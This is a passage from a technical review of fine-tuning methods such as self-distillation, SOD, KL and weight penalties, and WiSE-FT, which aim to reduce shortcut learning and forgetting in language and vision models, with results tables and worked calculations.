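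*Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, adds a step from SDFT. When the model's own answer is wrong, the model is given the label and rewrites it. Training uses the original label only if the rewrite is also wrong. The group compared this method, S3FT, with SDFT on three datasets, again with Mistral.

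| Dataset | Before fine-tuning (%) | Plain fine-tuning (%) | SDFT (%) | S3FT (%) | Share of S3FT targets that are the model's own answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 40.3 | 53.4 | 54.8 | 56.9 | 49.5 |
| MBPP (programming) | 22.2 | 32.8 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 30.2 |
| Natural Questions (reading) | 64.7 | 60.0 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 66.0 |

S3FT did best on maths and programming and tied with SDFT on reading, where plain fine-tuning made the model worse. It also caused less forgetting. After training on GSM8K, the average score on four general benchmarks fell by 4.4 points with plain fine-tuning, 3.4 with SDFT and 2.5 with S3FT.

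The quality of the targets depends on how S3FT checks them. For programming, it runs each program on the dataset's test cases. For reading, it uses a language model, whose judgments matched people's on 86% of 200 answers. The method probably accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones.

### Matching probabilities instead of text

SDFT and the two selective methods still train the model to reproduce one particular text. Gold-Conditioned Distillation (GCD), which Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) describe in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, keeps the labelled text but softens the target at each word. It runs two copies of a model along the labelled answer. The teacher's prompt includes the complete labelled answer and a request to repeat it, while the student's prompt contains only the question. At every token, both copies have access to the preceding part of the labelled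 answer and give probabilities for what comes next. Training minimises

the average over all tokens t of KL(qₜ‖pₜ),

where qₜ is the teacher's distribution and pₜ is the student's. Only the student trains directly. The teacher's weights follow slowly, moving 1% of the way towards the student's after each update.

Suppose the next word in the label is "weight", and the teacher gives "weight" a probability of 0.6 and "mass" 0.4. If the student gives them 0.9 and 0.1, plain fine-tuning would raise the probability of "weight" further. GCD would lower it towards 0.6, since "mass" would also have been a reasonable choice.

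Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a dataset of requests that require software tools. Accuracy rose from 34.0% to 60.8% with plain fine-tuning and to 66.3% with GCD. Both methods caused practically the same amount of forgetting, with the average over five general benchmarks falling from 64.4 to 59.7. They also tried label smoothing, the comparison missing from SOD's inference experiments. It beat plain fine-tuning by at most three points and did worse with some settings. So the teacher's particular alternatives seem to matter, not just the lower confidence.

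Zhu and colleagues then examined the tokens where the teacher gave the labelled word a probability below 0.85. The alternatives were mostly near-synonyms, such as "impacted" and "influenced", or different ways to begin a step of reasoning. After plain fine-tuning, the model gave the labelled word an average probability of 0.94 at these tokens, compared with 0.86 after GCD.

### Bias in wording and bias in content

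Suppose every summary in a news dataset is a clipped, ten-word headline. A model that restates these summaries in its usual full sentences removes this bias in wording from the training targets. But if every summary covers only the opening of its article, the restated summaries will mostly cover the opening too. This is a bias in content, meaning in which answer the label gives.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that fine-tuning can't separate the wanted behaviour from a feature that always accompanies it. Rewriting can separate them only if it changes the unwanted feature and preserves the wanted behaviour.

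SOD's position shortcuts are biases in content. In the Gambhir example from CANARD, a model shown the dataset's question might only reword it, for instance as "How did Gambhir perform as captain?", and so ask about the same sentence. Without seeing the dataset's question, FlanT5-large asked about other sentences. SOD needs this kind of difference, and showing the model the dataset's question would remove it.

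The selective methods have the same problem when a question has one correct answer. On the CANARD questions, the model's own answer would replace a label only if it was equivalent to the label, so it too would come from one of the two favoured places. If the model answered from elsewhere, a selective method would use the label or a rewritten version of it. Except where the judge made a mistake, every training target would therefore support the shortcut, whereas some of SOD's unpruned answers might not.

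GCD can't represent a different answer either, because both copies follow the labelled text. Suppose the label begins "Gaston became" and another sentence in the passage begins "Gaston worked". Even if the teacher gave "worked" some probability after "Gaston", the next prediction would still follow "became", so the model would never train on the rest of the other answer. For inference tasks, where the answer is a single word, a teacher with the label in its prompt should put nearly all its probability on that word, so training on its output is almost the same as plain fine-tuning.

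Tasks with many good answers can be exceptions. A model restating a summary might add a fact from later in the article, and SDFT's check on final answers wouldn't reject it. In S3FT's programming task, a program only has to pass the tests, so it can use a different approach from the labelled one. A similar judge for written questions could check whether a question is sensible and answerable from the passage, without comparing it with the dataset's question. The method could then accept questions about other sentences and might reduce a bias in content, but only because the judge no longer uses the biased label as its standard.

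### What the experiments tested

The experiments for all four methods mainly measure how well a model learns the new task and how much of its previous ability it keeps. None of the experiments trains a model on data with a known shortcut and then tests it where that shortcut fails.

Selective Self-Rehearsal comes closest, because Gupta and colleagues also tested their models on datasets not used in training. Before fine-tuning, Mistral correctly identified whether a question was answerable 69.8% of the time on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning. Plain fine-tuning on Natural Questions lowered this to 65.2%, while Selective Self-Rehearsal on the same dataset raised it to 71.5%. Plain fine-tuning had evidently changed the model in a way specific to Natural Questions. The model could have learned a shortcut for spotting unanswerable questions, but it could also have changed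 its style or lost some reasoning ability.

Their measure of answer quality raises a similar doubt, because it counts how many of the labelled answer's words appear in the response, which favours longer responses. Human ratings of the models trained on MultiDoc2Dial are better evidence that the difference was real. On a scale of 0 to 4, the average rating for MuSiQue answers was 2.47 before fine-tuning, 1.83 after plain fine-tuning and 2.78 after Selective Self-Rehearsal.

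The clearest evidence about a bias in format comes from a different method that is also called SDFT. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) have the student write its own response to each question. A copy of the model with the labelled answer in its prompt acts as the teacher. It gives probabilities for every token of the response, and the student trains to match them. They applied this method to Olmo-3-7B-Think, which reasons at length before answering, using medical questions whose labels contained no reasoning.

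Plain fine-tuning shortened the model's responses from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 on average, and accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. With the new method, responses averaged 4,180 tokens and accuracy rose to 43.7%. The labels left out reasoning, and the new method largely prevented the model from copying this omission. However, the model sometimes began responses with phrases such as "Based on the text..." when there was no text. It learned these phrases from the teacher, which used them because its prompt contained extra material. Ignoring the first few tokens of each response during training mostly solved this.

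### When the answer in view is wrong

If the content of the label always passed to the student, a wrong answer in the teacher's prompt should do as much harm as training on it directly. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, tested this with a method much like that of Shenfeld and colleagues. They collected right and wrong solutions to the same maths problems from a large Qwen model and used them to train a 4-billion-parameter model, either by direct imitation or by placing them in a teacher's prompt.

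On image-based test problems that the large model had solved and the small one had not, imitating right solutions raised accuracy by 5.3 points and imitating wrong ones raised it by 2.1. When the solutions were put in the teacher's prompt instead, right ones raised accuracy by 11.8 points and wrong ones by 11.1. Right and wrong solutions changed the teacher's probabilities in nearly the same way until close to the end of a response. The final answer made up only 2.3% of the tokens in these problems, so it had little influence on the loss.

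This is an exception to the argument about content, but it probably doesn't help with position bias. In CANARD the selected answer is the whole response, and in an inference task it is the only word. The wrong solutions were also likely to be near misses, because Radevski and colleagues used only problems that the large model had solved at least once. The labels in SOD's inference datasets are bare final answers, which *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this kind of training, describes as the riskiest information to give the teacher.

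### Adding explanations

A model given the label can also explain it, which adds content that the label lacks. In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) tested this on training data with known shortcuts. For each task, they selected 1,000 training examples in which an irrelevant input feature, such as being longer than average, always occurred with one label and never with the other. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to write an explanation before its answer, then tested it on ordinary examples without this pattern.

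In one version, GPT-3 wrote the training explanations itself, with the correct label and a few worked examples in its prompt. Training on these explanations raised average accuracy over plain fine-tuning by 8.3 points on CREAK, a fact-checking dataset, and by 10.1 on a two-label version of SNLI. The model's answers also depended less on the irrelevant feature. Human-written explanations gave somewhat larger accuracy gains, of 10.0 and 13.1 points.

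The labels were the same as in plain fine-tuning, and all of them still fitted the shortcut, so the benefit came from the explanations. For a claim about the crack in the Liberty Bell, the human explanation is that the bell is famous for its large crack. Unlike the claim's length, this fact bears on whether the claim is true. When Ludan and colleagues replaced each example's explanation with one from a different example with the same label, the average gain over plain fine-tuning fell from 10.25 points to 2.85.

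Text written with the label in view can therefore reduce a bias in content if it gives the model something better to rely on than the shortcut. An explanation for CANARD could show which words in a sentence answer the question. But every such sentence would still be in a favoured place, and Ludan and colleagues tested only tasks with two possible answers. Model size may also be an obstacle. With human explanations, the average gain was 6.9 points for the largest GPT-3 model but 1.8 for the smallest, which has 2.7 billion parameters. The even smaller T5-base relied less on the irrelevant features but became no more accurate.

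Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, had less success with models of 140 to 774 million parameters. They trained the models on human explanations for SNLI and tested them on HANS and on SNLI examples where common shortcuts fail. Explanations helped BART and GPT-2 models when there was little training data, but often made them less robust when there was more. Both sizes of T5 did worse on HANS with explanations, whatever the amount of data. These models gave the label before the explanation, so their answers, unlike GPT-3's, couldn't draw on it. This order and the models' size may explain part of the difference.

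## Training on task labels and reference answers together

Unlike SDFT and the related methods, SOD trains on both the labelled answer and the reference answer. Liu and colleagues combine the two in one loss:

L = (1 − α) × (loss on the label) + α × (loss on the reference answer)

The mixing weight α is 0.2 for the two inference datasets, the two dialogue datasets and question answering on CoQAR, and 0.1 for everything else. When the answers are text, each loss is the negative log of the probability the model gives to the whole answer.

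The reference answer can account for much of the loss even when its weight, α, is small. Suppose α is 0.1 and the model gives the label a probability of 0.5 and the reference answer 0.05. The two losses are 0.69 and 3.00, so after weighting, the reference answer contributes about a third of the total. If the model then learns the label almost perfectly and the reference answer's probability falls to 0.001, nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the reference answer. The reference loss mainly stops the model from ruling out everything except the label.

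### A blended target

Suppose for now that SOD used every reference answer without pruning, and that the reference model produced each one by sampling from its own probabilities. Let q(a) be the probability that the reference model gives to an answer a, and p(a) the probability that the model in training gives it. Each answer then appears as a target with probability q(a), so the average loss on the reference answers is

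−Σ q(a) log p(a) = H(q) + KL(q‖p).

H(q) is the entropy of q, which measures how varied the reference model's answers are. It stays constant because the reference model isn't updated during training. Training on the samples is therefore the same, on average, as penalising the KL divergence between the two models.

Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove this in *In-Context Editing*, a paper on adding new facts to a language model, although one line of the proof prints the two distributions in the wrong order.

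With the labels included, the whole loss becomes

−Σ m(a) log p(a), where m(a) = (1 − α) × label(a) + α × q(a),

and label(a) is 1 for the labelled answer and 0 for any other. This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss with a blended target, and it is lowest when p equals m.

The result comes from *KL-Divergence Regularized Deep Neural Network Adaptation For Improved Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, in which Yu, Yao and colleagues (2013) adapted a general speech recogniser using small sets of new recordings. They penalised divergence from the original recogniser's outputs and showed that this only changes the training target. Many papers write the loss as the label loss plus β times the divergence, which is equivalent to α = β/(1 + β), so a β of 0.25 corresponds to an α of 0.2.

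Suppose the correct answers in a training set always come from the sentence next to the previous answer. The reference model chooses that sentence 40% of the time, and α, the weight on the reference answer, is 0.2. The blended target for the adjacent sentence is then 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 40% = 88%. If pruning leaves a reference answer for only one input in five, the target for the other four is 100%, and the average is 97.6%.

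For question answering on CANARD, α is only 0.1, so the corresponding figures would be 94% and 98.8%. Pruning by overlap with the label probably raises them further.

The order of the two distributions in the divergence matters. KL(q‖p) grows without limit as the model's probability for the adjacent sentence approaches 100%, because the model then assigns almost no probability to answers that the reference model gives 60% of the time. KL(p‖q) never exceeds log(1/0.4), or 0.92, in this example. With α still at 0.2, using KL(p‖q) as the penalty would make the best prediction about 98% instead of 88%.

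### What happens during training

The model being trained starts as a copy of the reference model, so the divergence between them is initially zero. Unpruned samples therefore have no effect on average at first, and the first steps of training are ordinary fine-tuning. The samples begin to affect training as the labels move the model away from the reference model.

Qi and colleagues prove a related result about training a model on the labelled answer followed by a continuation that the model itself has sampled. The continuation adds nothing to training on the label alone, because its part of the loss is the divergence of a distribution from itself, which is zero.

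Pruned answers no longer follow the reference model's probabilities, so from the first training step they push the model towards the kind of answer that survives pruning. The derivation above strictly applies only to the unpruned version of SOD. That version did worse than plain fine-tuning on bias-conflicting examples in six of the ten combinations of task and dataset, so the KL penalty alone can't explain SOD's gains.

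Another choice is whether to update the reference during training. Qi and colleagues train a model on targets it produces itself when the new fact is in its prompt. They compared targets from the current model with fixed targets from the original one. With fixed targets, the loss settled at a higher level, and in one example the model remained more likely to repeat part of the answer it had just learned. But updating the reference would be a mistake for debiasing, because the reference would learn the shortcut too and its answers would no longer counteract that shortcut.

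The inference tasks use a different second term. SOD masks the correct label, takes the most probable remaining one, and multiplies its loss by the probability s that the reference model gave it. The best prediction for the correct label is then

(1 − α) / (1 − α + αs).

With α at 0.2, this is 95% when s is 0.2 and 85% when s is 0.7. It can't fall below 80%, so on a training example the second term lowers the model's confidence without changing which label is best.

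An ordinary KL penalty would have had nearly the same effect. If the reference model gives the three labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the blended target for the correct label is 94% if the first label is correct and 84% if the second is. Masking changes these figures by only about one percentage point. Liu and colleagues introduce masking to avoid strengthening the bias, but a reference answer that repeats the label can't push the blended target above the 100% target used in plain fine-tuning.

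### From training inputs to new ones

A model that gives the adjacent sentence a probability of 88% would still choose it for every training question if it always gives its most probable answer. The reference answers can help only if they change the model's behavior on other questions, where the evidence may support a different answer.

In a simplified example of how this could work, each passage has two candidate sentences, one next to the previous answer and one further away. The model estimates how well each sentence fits the question, then multiplies the odds of the adjacent one by a fixed factor that represents its preference for adjacency. If both sentences fit the training questions equally well, the factor alone must account for the training targets. The table shows the factor that each kind of training would produce, and how the model would then answer a new question whose wording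 favours the distant sentence by 20 to 1.

| Training targets | Average target for the adjacent sentence | Factor favouring adjacency | Probability of the distant sentence on the new question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 100% | Grows as long as training continues | Falls towards 0% |
| α = 0.2, one reference answer in five kept | 97.6% | 41 | 33% |
| α = 0.2, all reference answers kept | 88% | 7.3 | 73% |

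Changing the training targets from 97.6% to 88% is enough to reverse the answer to the new question. Real training questions contain evidence for the labelled sentence, so the factor would be smaller in every row. Fine-tuning also stops long before the factor in the first row becomes extreme. Still, the example shows why a method that barely affects the model's answers on its training data could affect its answers elsewhere, and why pruning most of the reference answers could remove much of the benefit.

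Staying close to the reference doesn't always help. In the classifier that illustrated Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem, the content and position features agree in every training example. Plain fine-tuning raises both weights by about the same amount, so accuracy stays at 73% on test examples where the features disagree.

Adding the starting model's own predictions with an α of 0.2 lowers the target from 95% to about 91%. Both weights now rise less, but still by equal amounts. The model is therefore less confident but no less dependent on position, and its accuracy on those test examples is again 73%.

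The result changes if position is easier to learn than content. Suppose the position feature takes the values +2 and −2, so each training step changes its weight twice as much and the same weight has twice the effect. When the features disagree, plain fine-tuning then lowers the probability of the correct answer from 73% to 46%. With the reference predictions, it falls only to 56%, so the correct answer remains the more likely one.

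Nam and colleagues found that a bias harms a model when it is easier to learn than the task. If the shortcut accounts for most of the early progress in fine-tuning, anything that limits learning will limit learning of the shortcut most. Such a limit could then reduce bias even if the reference model's answers contained no useful information about the task.

The penalty is also limited because it compares the two models only on the training inputs, which in CANARD are 500 questions that all fit the shortcut. FlanT5-large has hundreds of millions of weights, and many different settings of those weights could match the blended target on these questions but behave differently on other inputs.

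### Choosing the mixing weight

Liu and colleagues trained SOD with values of α up to 0.5 and tested it on bias-conflicting examples. For question answering on CoQAR, ROUGE-L was 53.6 at α = 0.1 and 52.7 at α = 0.5, compared with 52.0 for plain fine-tuning. SOD did better than plain fine-tuning at every tested value of α on the four combinations of task and dataset they discuss in detail, and in most cases across all ten combinations.

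They explain the decline as a trade-off in which a higher α reduces position bias further but also makes the model imitate more low-quality answers. This is plausible, but the sweep measures only the overall score. Separating the two effects would require recording how often the model's answers come from the favoured positions at each α.

The decline is surprisingly small. The untuned model scored 39.8 on these questions, so a model halfway between it and plain fine-tuning would score about 46. One likely reason the actual score is much higher is that pruning discards most of the reference answers. If it keeps 20% of them, their share of the total weight is only about 10% when α is 0.5. The sweep therefore covers a narrower range of weights than the α values suggest, and doesn't show what happens when the reference answers actually have half the weight.

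A developer using SOD couldn't repeat this sweep, because it needs bias-conflicting examples with correct answers. The available validation set has the same skew as the training set, so tuning α on it could easily give the wrong value. On bias-aligned test questions from CANARD, plain fine-tuning scored 67.5 and SOD 65.7, so a developer tuning on similar questions would probably set α to zero. On CoQAR, SOD scored higher on the bias-aligned questions too (66.3 against 64.6), so the developer would probably have kept SOD.

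Speech recognition doesn't have this problem, because the developer has recordings of the speaker the system is meant for. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Evaluation of Speaker Adaptation on DNN based Acoustic Model*, used the same loss to adapt a recogniser for standard Mandarin to ten people with regional accents. They gave the old model's outputs weights from 0.0625 to 0.5. A weight of 0.25 was best with very few or very many recordings, and 0.0625 was better in between.

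Their results also show that the reference doesn't have to be accurate. Before adaptation, the recogniser's character error rate ranged from 3% to 57% across speakers, and the speaker with the highest error rate improved most with the blended target. The blended target was less reliable for people with slight accents, where the original recogniser was already good and changing its weights could do harm. In this application, the old model's outputs mainly prevented overfitting. Retraining without them began to overfit with more than 200 recordings, while training with them remained stable.

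### A separate weight for each example

SOD uses the same α for every example in a dataset. Beier Zhu and colleagues took a different approach in 2023 with ProReg, a method for models that handle images and text together. ProReg combines the label loss with a KL term that draws the model towards its own zero-shot prediction, and sets the balance between them separately for each training example. The KL term has the weight

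w = f / (f + z),

where f is the probability that the model being fine-tuned gives to the true class, and z is the probability that the zero-shot model gives it.

If f is 0.9 and z is 0.3, w is 0.75. If f is 0.3 and z is 0.9, w is 0.25. The formula therefore gives the zero-shot prediction more influence when it is worse than the fine-tuned model's. The stated rationale seems to require the opposite, with the zero-shot prediction having more influence when the fine-tuned model is less confident in the true class than the zero-shot model. Putting z in the numerator instead of f would do this.

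The next table compares the two versions, assuming that the label loss has the remaining weight, 1 − w, and that the KL term takes its arguments in the same order as in the derivation above. The blended target for the true class is then 1 − w(1 − z).

| f | z | w with the printed formula | Target with the printed formula | w with the formula reversed | Target with the formula reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
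| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 47.5% | 0.25 | 82.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 97.5% | 0.75 | 92.5% |

The direction matters a great deal when the zero-shot model is unsure, but hardly at all when it is already confident in the true class, because its prediction then nearly agrees with the label. The printed formula also limits how far training can raise f. As f rises, so does w, and the label and the zero-shot prediction pull f equally in opposite directions when f equals the square root of z. For an example with a z of 0.3, f would settle at about 55%, however long the training.

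There is a good argument that the printed version can reduce bias. When the fine-tuned model assigns high probability to an answer that the untuned model gave low probability, a shortcut may be responsible, and pulling the model back toward the untuned model's outputs would weaken that shortcut. But the fine-tuned model may instead have learned a real skill that the untuned model lacked, and the formula would weaken that too. The two probabilities alone don't distinguish these cases.

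VQA-CP tests models on questions about images, with common answers that differ between the training and test data. ProReg scored 54.89 on it, compared with 53.15 for a constant weight and 53.48 for an ensemble of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models. Varying the weight therefore seems to add one or two points. The comparison with a constant weight doesn't show which direction of variation is better, since a constant lies between the two.

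*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) weights examples in the direction that ProReg's rationale suggests. To concentrate on difficult examples, it multiplies its KL term by 1 − f, so an example with an f of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1 and one with an f of 0.3 gets 0.7. However, the method is meant to protect CLIP against images that someone has altered to fool it, rather than to remove dataset bias. The original model makes the reference prediction from the unaltered image, so the prediction is likely to be most useful on examples where the alteration has misled the model being trained. With a dataset shortcut, both models get the same input, so the reference may not be most useful on the examples where the shortcut misleads the model being trained.

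### Penalising changes to the weights

A model can also stay close to its starting point without any reference answers. Utama and colleagues achieved this by penalising changes to the pre-trained weights. Their loss is

L = α × (loss on the labels) + (1 − α) × (λ/2) × Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ is a weight of the model in training, θᵢ* is its pre-trained value, and λ is 5,000. Here α multiplies the label loss, the reverse of its role in SOD.

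The penalty is a simplified form of elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to each weight according to its importance for the original task. Measuring that importance requires some of the original training data. Utama and colleagues avoided needing that data by penalizing changes to all weights equally.

α also changes during training, following an S-shaped curve that reaches 50% after 60% of the steps. In a run of 1,000 steps, α would start at about 0.2% and end at about 98%. The penalty dominates early and fades later, although 2% of 5,000 is still a considerable penalty at the end.

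The table gives results for RoBERTa-large with 512 examples per label. The last column shows a cruder alternative, which keeps the lowest 18 layers fixed and trains the rest.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Plain fine-tuning | With the weight penalty | With 18 layers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 51.1 | 84.3 | 82.7 | 76.5 |
| HANS (challenge set) | 62.6 | 54.8 | 60.2 | 61.6 |
| QQP | 35.4 | 82.1 | 81.5 | 78.6 |
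| PAWS (challenge set) | 51.8 | 29.6 | 37.1 | 35.6 |
| SNLI | 49.7 | 88.1 | 87.6 | 84.5 |
| Scramble Test (challenge set) | 64.7 | 50.1 | 55.4 | 45.3 |

The penalty improved all three challenge scores and lowered scores on the ordinary tests by no more than 1.6 points. It recovered about two thirds of what fine-tuning had lost on HANS, but only about a third on PAWS and the Scramble Test. Fixing 18 layers did slightly better than the penalty on HANS, but it lowered the MNLI score by nearly eight points and made the Scramble Test result worse than plain fine-tuning. Fixing only 6 or 12 layers didn't help on HANS.

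The benefit was largest with about 32 examples per label, then levelled off as the training set grew. It was also largest on the part of HANS where the second sentence rearranges words from the first, and the untuned model had done best on that part too. We would expect this if the penalty works by preserving an existing ability.

Wang and colleagues distinguish penalties that keep the model's outputs close to the original's from penalties that keep its weights close. Closeness in one doesn't guarantee closeness in the other, because a small change to some weights can alter many answers, while a large change to others may alter hardly any. The output penalty limits changes in the model's answers directly, but only where there are training inputs. The weight penalty needs no inputs, so it applies everywhere, but it restricts useful and harmful changes alike.

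The weight penalty would be an informative comparison for SOD because it has no reference answers to generate or prune, and so can't introduce their factual errors. Liu and colleagues don't test it, so it is unclear how much of SOD's gain depends on what the reference answers contain and how much would come from any method that limits how much the model changes.

The choice of which weights to restrain may matter too. *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024) trains only the matrix that maps CLIP's image features into the space shared with text, and penalises squared differences from the matrix's original values. The strength of the penalty depends on the number of training examples. In the paper's experiments, this worked better than training and penalising the weights of many layers. The penalty is meant to keep CLIP from losing its general abilities as it learns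 from a few examples, and the paper does not argue that it prevents shortcuts.

### Averaging the weights after training

The penalties above restrain a model while it trains. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, let it train normally and move it part of the way back afterwards. Their method, WiSE-FT, replaces each weight with

(1 − α) × (its zero-shot value) + α × (its fine-tuned value).

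α is the fine-tuned model's share, and the recommended value is 0.5 when nothing is known about the new data. The result is a single model of the original size, so running it takes no more compute.

Fine-tuning CLIP can cause a problem similar to the one Utama and colleagues found in language models. When CLIP's developers, Radford and colleagues, retrained the last layer of a large CLIP model on ImageNet, its ImageNet accuracy rose from about 76% to 85%. Its average accuracy on five related test sets, which include sketches, sculptures and objects in unusual scenes, fell from 73.3% to 71.8%. When all layers were trained, equally averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models raised accuracy on the five sets by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods, and ImageNet accuracy also rose. On six further pairs of training and test data, this averaging improved on plain fine-tuning by 1.7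 to 23.2 points and lowered accuracy on the original kind of data by at most 0.3 points.

If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the weights is exactly the same as averaging the two models' scores for each class. These scores behave like log-odds, so with two classes and both models counted equally, the prediction follows the model that assigns its answer the higher probability. WiSE-FT then corrects a shortcut only if the zero-shot model assigns the right answer a higher probability than the fine-tuned model assigns the wrong one. Wortsman and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the method works because the two models' predictions complement each other.

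When all layers change, there is no such equivalence, and averaging the weights of two networks usually produces a network that is no better than random. Averaging works here because one model was trained starting from the other's weights. Accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the two sets of weights, although Wortsman and colleagues regard the reason as an open problem.

SOD uses the reference model only on the training inputs and then discards it, so any effect on a new input depends on how the trained model generalises. In WiSE-FT, half of every weight comes from the zero-shot model, which therefore influences every answer directly. A developer can also try different values of α without retraining, but still needs suitable test data to choose between them. Wortsman and colleagues found the same difficulty with ordinary fine-tuning, where small changes in settings such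 as the learning rate greatly affected robustness, but accuracy on the original kind of data didn't show which settings were best.

The evidence for WiSE-FT comes mostly from tests on natural changes in the data, such as a different style of picture or photographs from another region. These tests don't isolate a known shortcut as HANS and the CANARD split do. A model could do better on sketches because it has kept a broader representation of lemons, without relying any less on a misleading background.

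Later results are more mixed. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) compares several ways of fine-tuning CLIP and measures robustness to each visual factor separately instead of reporting one average. WiSE-FT improved both accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, but slightly weakened robustness to one of the factors. No method was best at all three of accuracy, detection and uncertainty estimation.

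How well the recommended equal average works also depends on how the model was fine-tuned. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) applies WiSE-FT to a CLIP model trained on partly masked images and finds that an α near 0.5 is no longer close to the best, probably because this training moves the weights out of the region where averaging works well. SOD also changes the training targets, so the usual value might not suit a model trained with it either.

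The same paper also tries using the equally averaged model as the teacher for a further round of fine-tuning. This teacher has already learned part of the task, so its answers should be more accurate than the untuned model's and need less pruning. On a skewed dataset, however, half of the change to its weights would come from training on the shortcut.

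## What the experiments show and how they were checked

Liu and colleagues tested SOD on eight datasets. They used CANARD and CoQAR for both answering and writing questions, which makes ten comparisons. For each dataset, they chose 500 bias-aligned examples for training and 250 more for validation (200 for Newsroom), then divided the test examples by the same rule. For the two conversational datasets, the rule was based on the distance from the previous answer. For replies and summaries, it was based on how closely the correct text resembles the start of the document or, on Mutual, the start of the list of candidate replies. For inference, it was based on whether a pair contains certain words that tend to go with one label.

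Every model in the table started from FlanT5-large. The last column gives the best score on bias-conflicting examples among the other methods that Liu and colleagues tested.

| Task and dataset | Bias-aligned, plain fine-tuning | Bias-aligned, SOD | Bias-conflicting, plain fine-tuning | Bias-conflicting, SOD | Bias-conflicting, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, SNLI | 92.0 | 92.0 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 87.0 |
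| Inference, QNLI | 94.3 | 94.3 | 89.8 | 90.9 | 89.7 |
| Answering questions, CoQAR | 64.6 | 66.3 | 51.9 | 53.7 | 52.3 |
| Answering questions, CANARD | 67.5 | 65.7 | 20.8 | 21.9 | 21.3 |
| Writing questions, CoQAR | 26.7 | 26.7 | 17.2 | 18.8 | 18.3 |
| Writing questions, CANARD | 26.0 | 25.9 | 21.6 | 22.4 | 21.8 |
| Replying from a document, Doc2dial | 38.7 | 40.6 | 36.0 | 38.3 | 35.9 |
| Choosing a reply, Mutual | 93.9 | 94.0 | 38.9 | 53.0 | 51.7 |
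| Summarising, CNN/DM | 26.9 | 27.1 | 16.8 | 17.3 | 15.1 |
| Summarising, Newsroom | 51.1 | 50.9 | 19.8 | 21.3 | 22.0 |

SOD did better than plain fine-tuning on bias-conflicting examples in all ten comparisons. The gain was 14.1 points on Mutual and between 0.4 and 2.3 points in the other nine. Changes on bias-aligned examples ranged from −1.8 to +1.9 points, so the method lowers scores little, if at all, on data that resembles the training set.

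The trained models still rely heavily on the shortcuts. On CANARD questions, the gap between the two groups was 46.7 points after plain fine-tuning and 43.8 after SOD. On Mutual, it was 55.0 points after plain fine-tuning and 41.0 after SOD, but only 4.1 before fine-tuning. The large gain on Mutual is uncertain, because it was 1.6 points in the earlier version of the paper. A typical gain is a little over one point.

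Liu and colleagues describe SOD as one to two points better than plain fine-tuning and every other method on almost all tasks, but it beats the strongest alternative in each row by a point or more in only four of the ten rows. On bias-conflicting Newsroom articles, SOD scored 21.3, while a simple method that randomly shifts positions in the input during training, so that position predicts the answer less well, scored 22.0. That method scored 3.4 points lower on bias-aligned articles. On Mutual, FocusL reached 51.7 without reference answers by giving more weight to the words of a reply that draw on the document, but it lost 10.9 points on bias-aligned examples.

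Some of the methods SOD is compared with are not meant to reduce bias. MarCQAp marks earlier answers in the passage, GenX is an extractive summariser, and SG-CQG is designed to generate varied questions. Beating them is weak evidence that SOD is a good way to remove a shortcut.

### How certain the gains are

Liu and colleagues ran significance tests and list a significant gain over plain fine-tuning only for CNN/DM. For five other comparisons, they list a significant gain over MarCQAp or FocusL. They list no significant gain for SNLI, QNLI, Newsroom or CANARD question answering, and the CANARD task is the clearest case of a position shortcut.

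Liu and colleagues also report only one score per method and don't show how much it would vary if they repeated the training, which can be a lot for models trained on only 500 examples. The choice of test examples also matters for the smallest gains. An accuracy of 88% on SNLI's 5,000 bias-conflicting test pairs has a standard error of about 0.46 points, which is more than SOD's gain of 0.4. A test that compares the two models on each pair could detect a smaller difference, but they don't report one for SNLI.

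The consistency of the gains is the strongest sign that they are real. SOD won all ten main comparisons, and it also did better than plain fine-tuning in most cases when Liu and colleagues varied the training set size from 50 to 1,000 examples.

These runs also show that SOD's benefit is small. On the CANARD question-writing task, plain fine-tuning scored 19.7 on bias-conflicting examples when trained on 50 examples, 21.6 when trained on 500, and 22.5 when trained on 1,000. SOD scored 22.4 when trained on 500. Doubling the training set from 500 to 1,000 therefore helped about as much as adding reference answers, even though the extra examples presumably had the same skew.

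### What the scores measure

Liu and colleagues score eight of the ten comparisons by ROUGE-L, which can give a wrong answer credit for sharing words with the right one. In one conversation from Mutual, a man says he had his performance evaluation today and the manager praised him. The correct reply is "Yeah, you were praised by the manager, weren't you?" Another candidate also mentions the manager's praise but puts the evaluation on the wrong day. A model that chose it would score about 52, close to SOD's average of 53.0. Since the task is to pick one of four replies, accuracy would have been a simpler and more exact measure.

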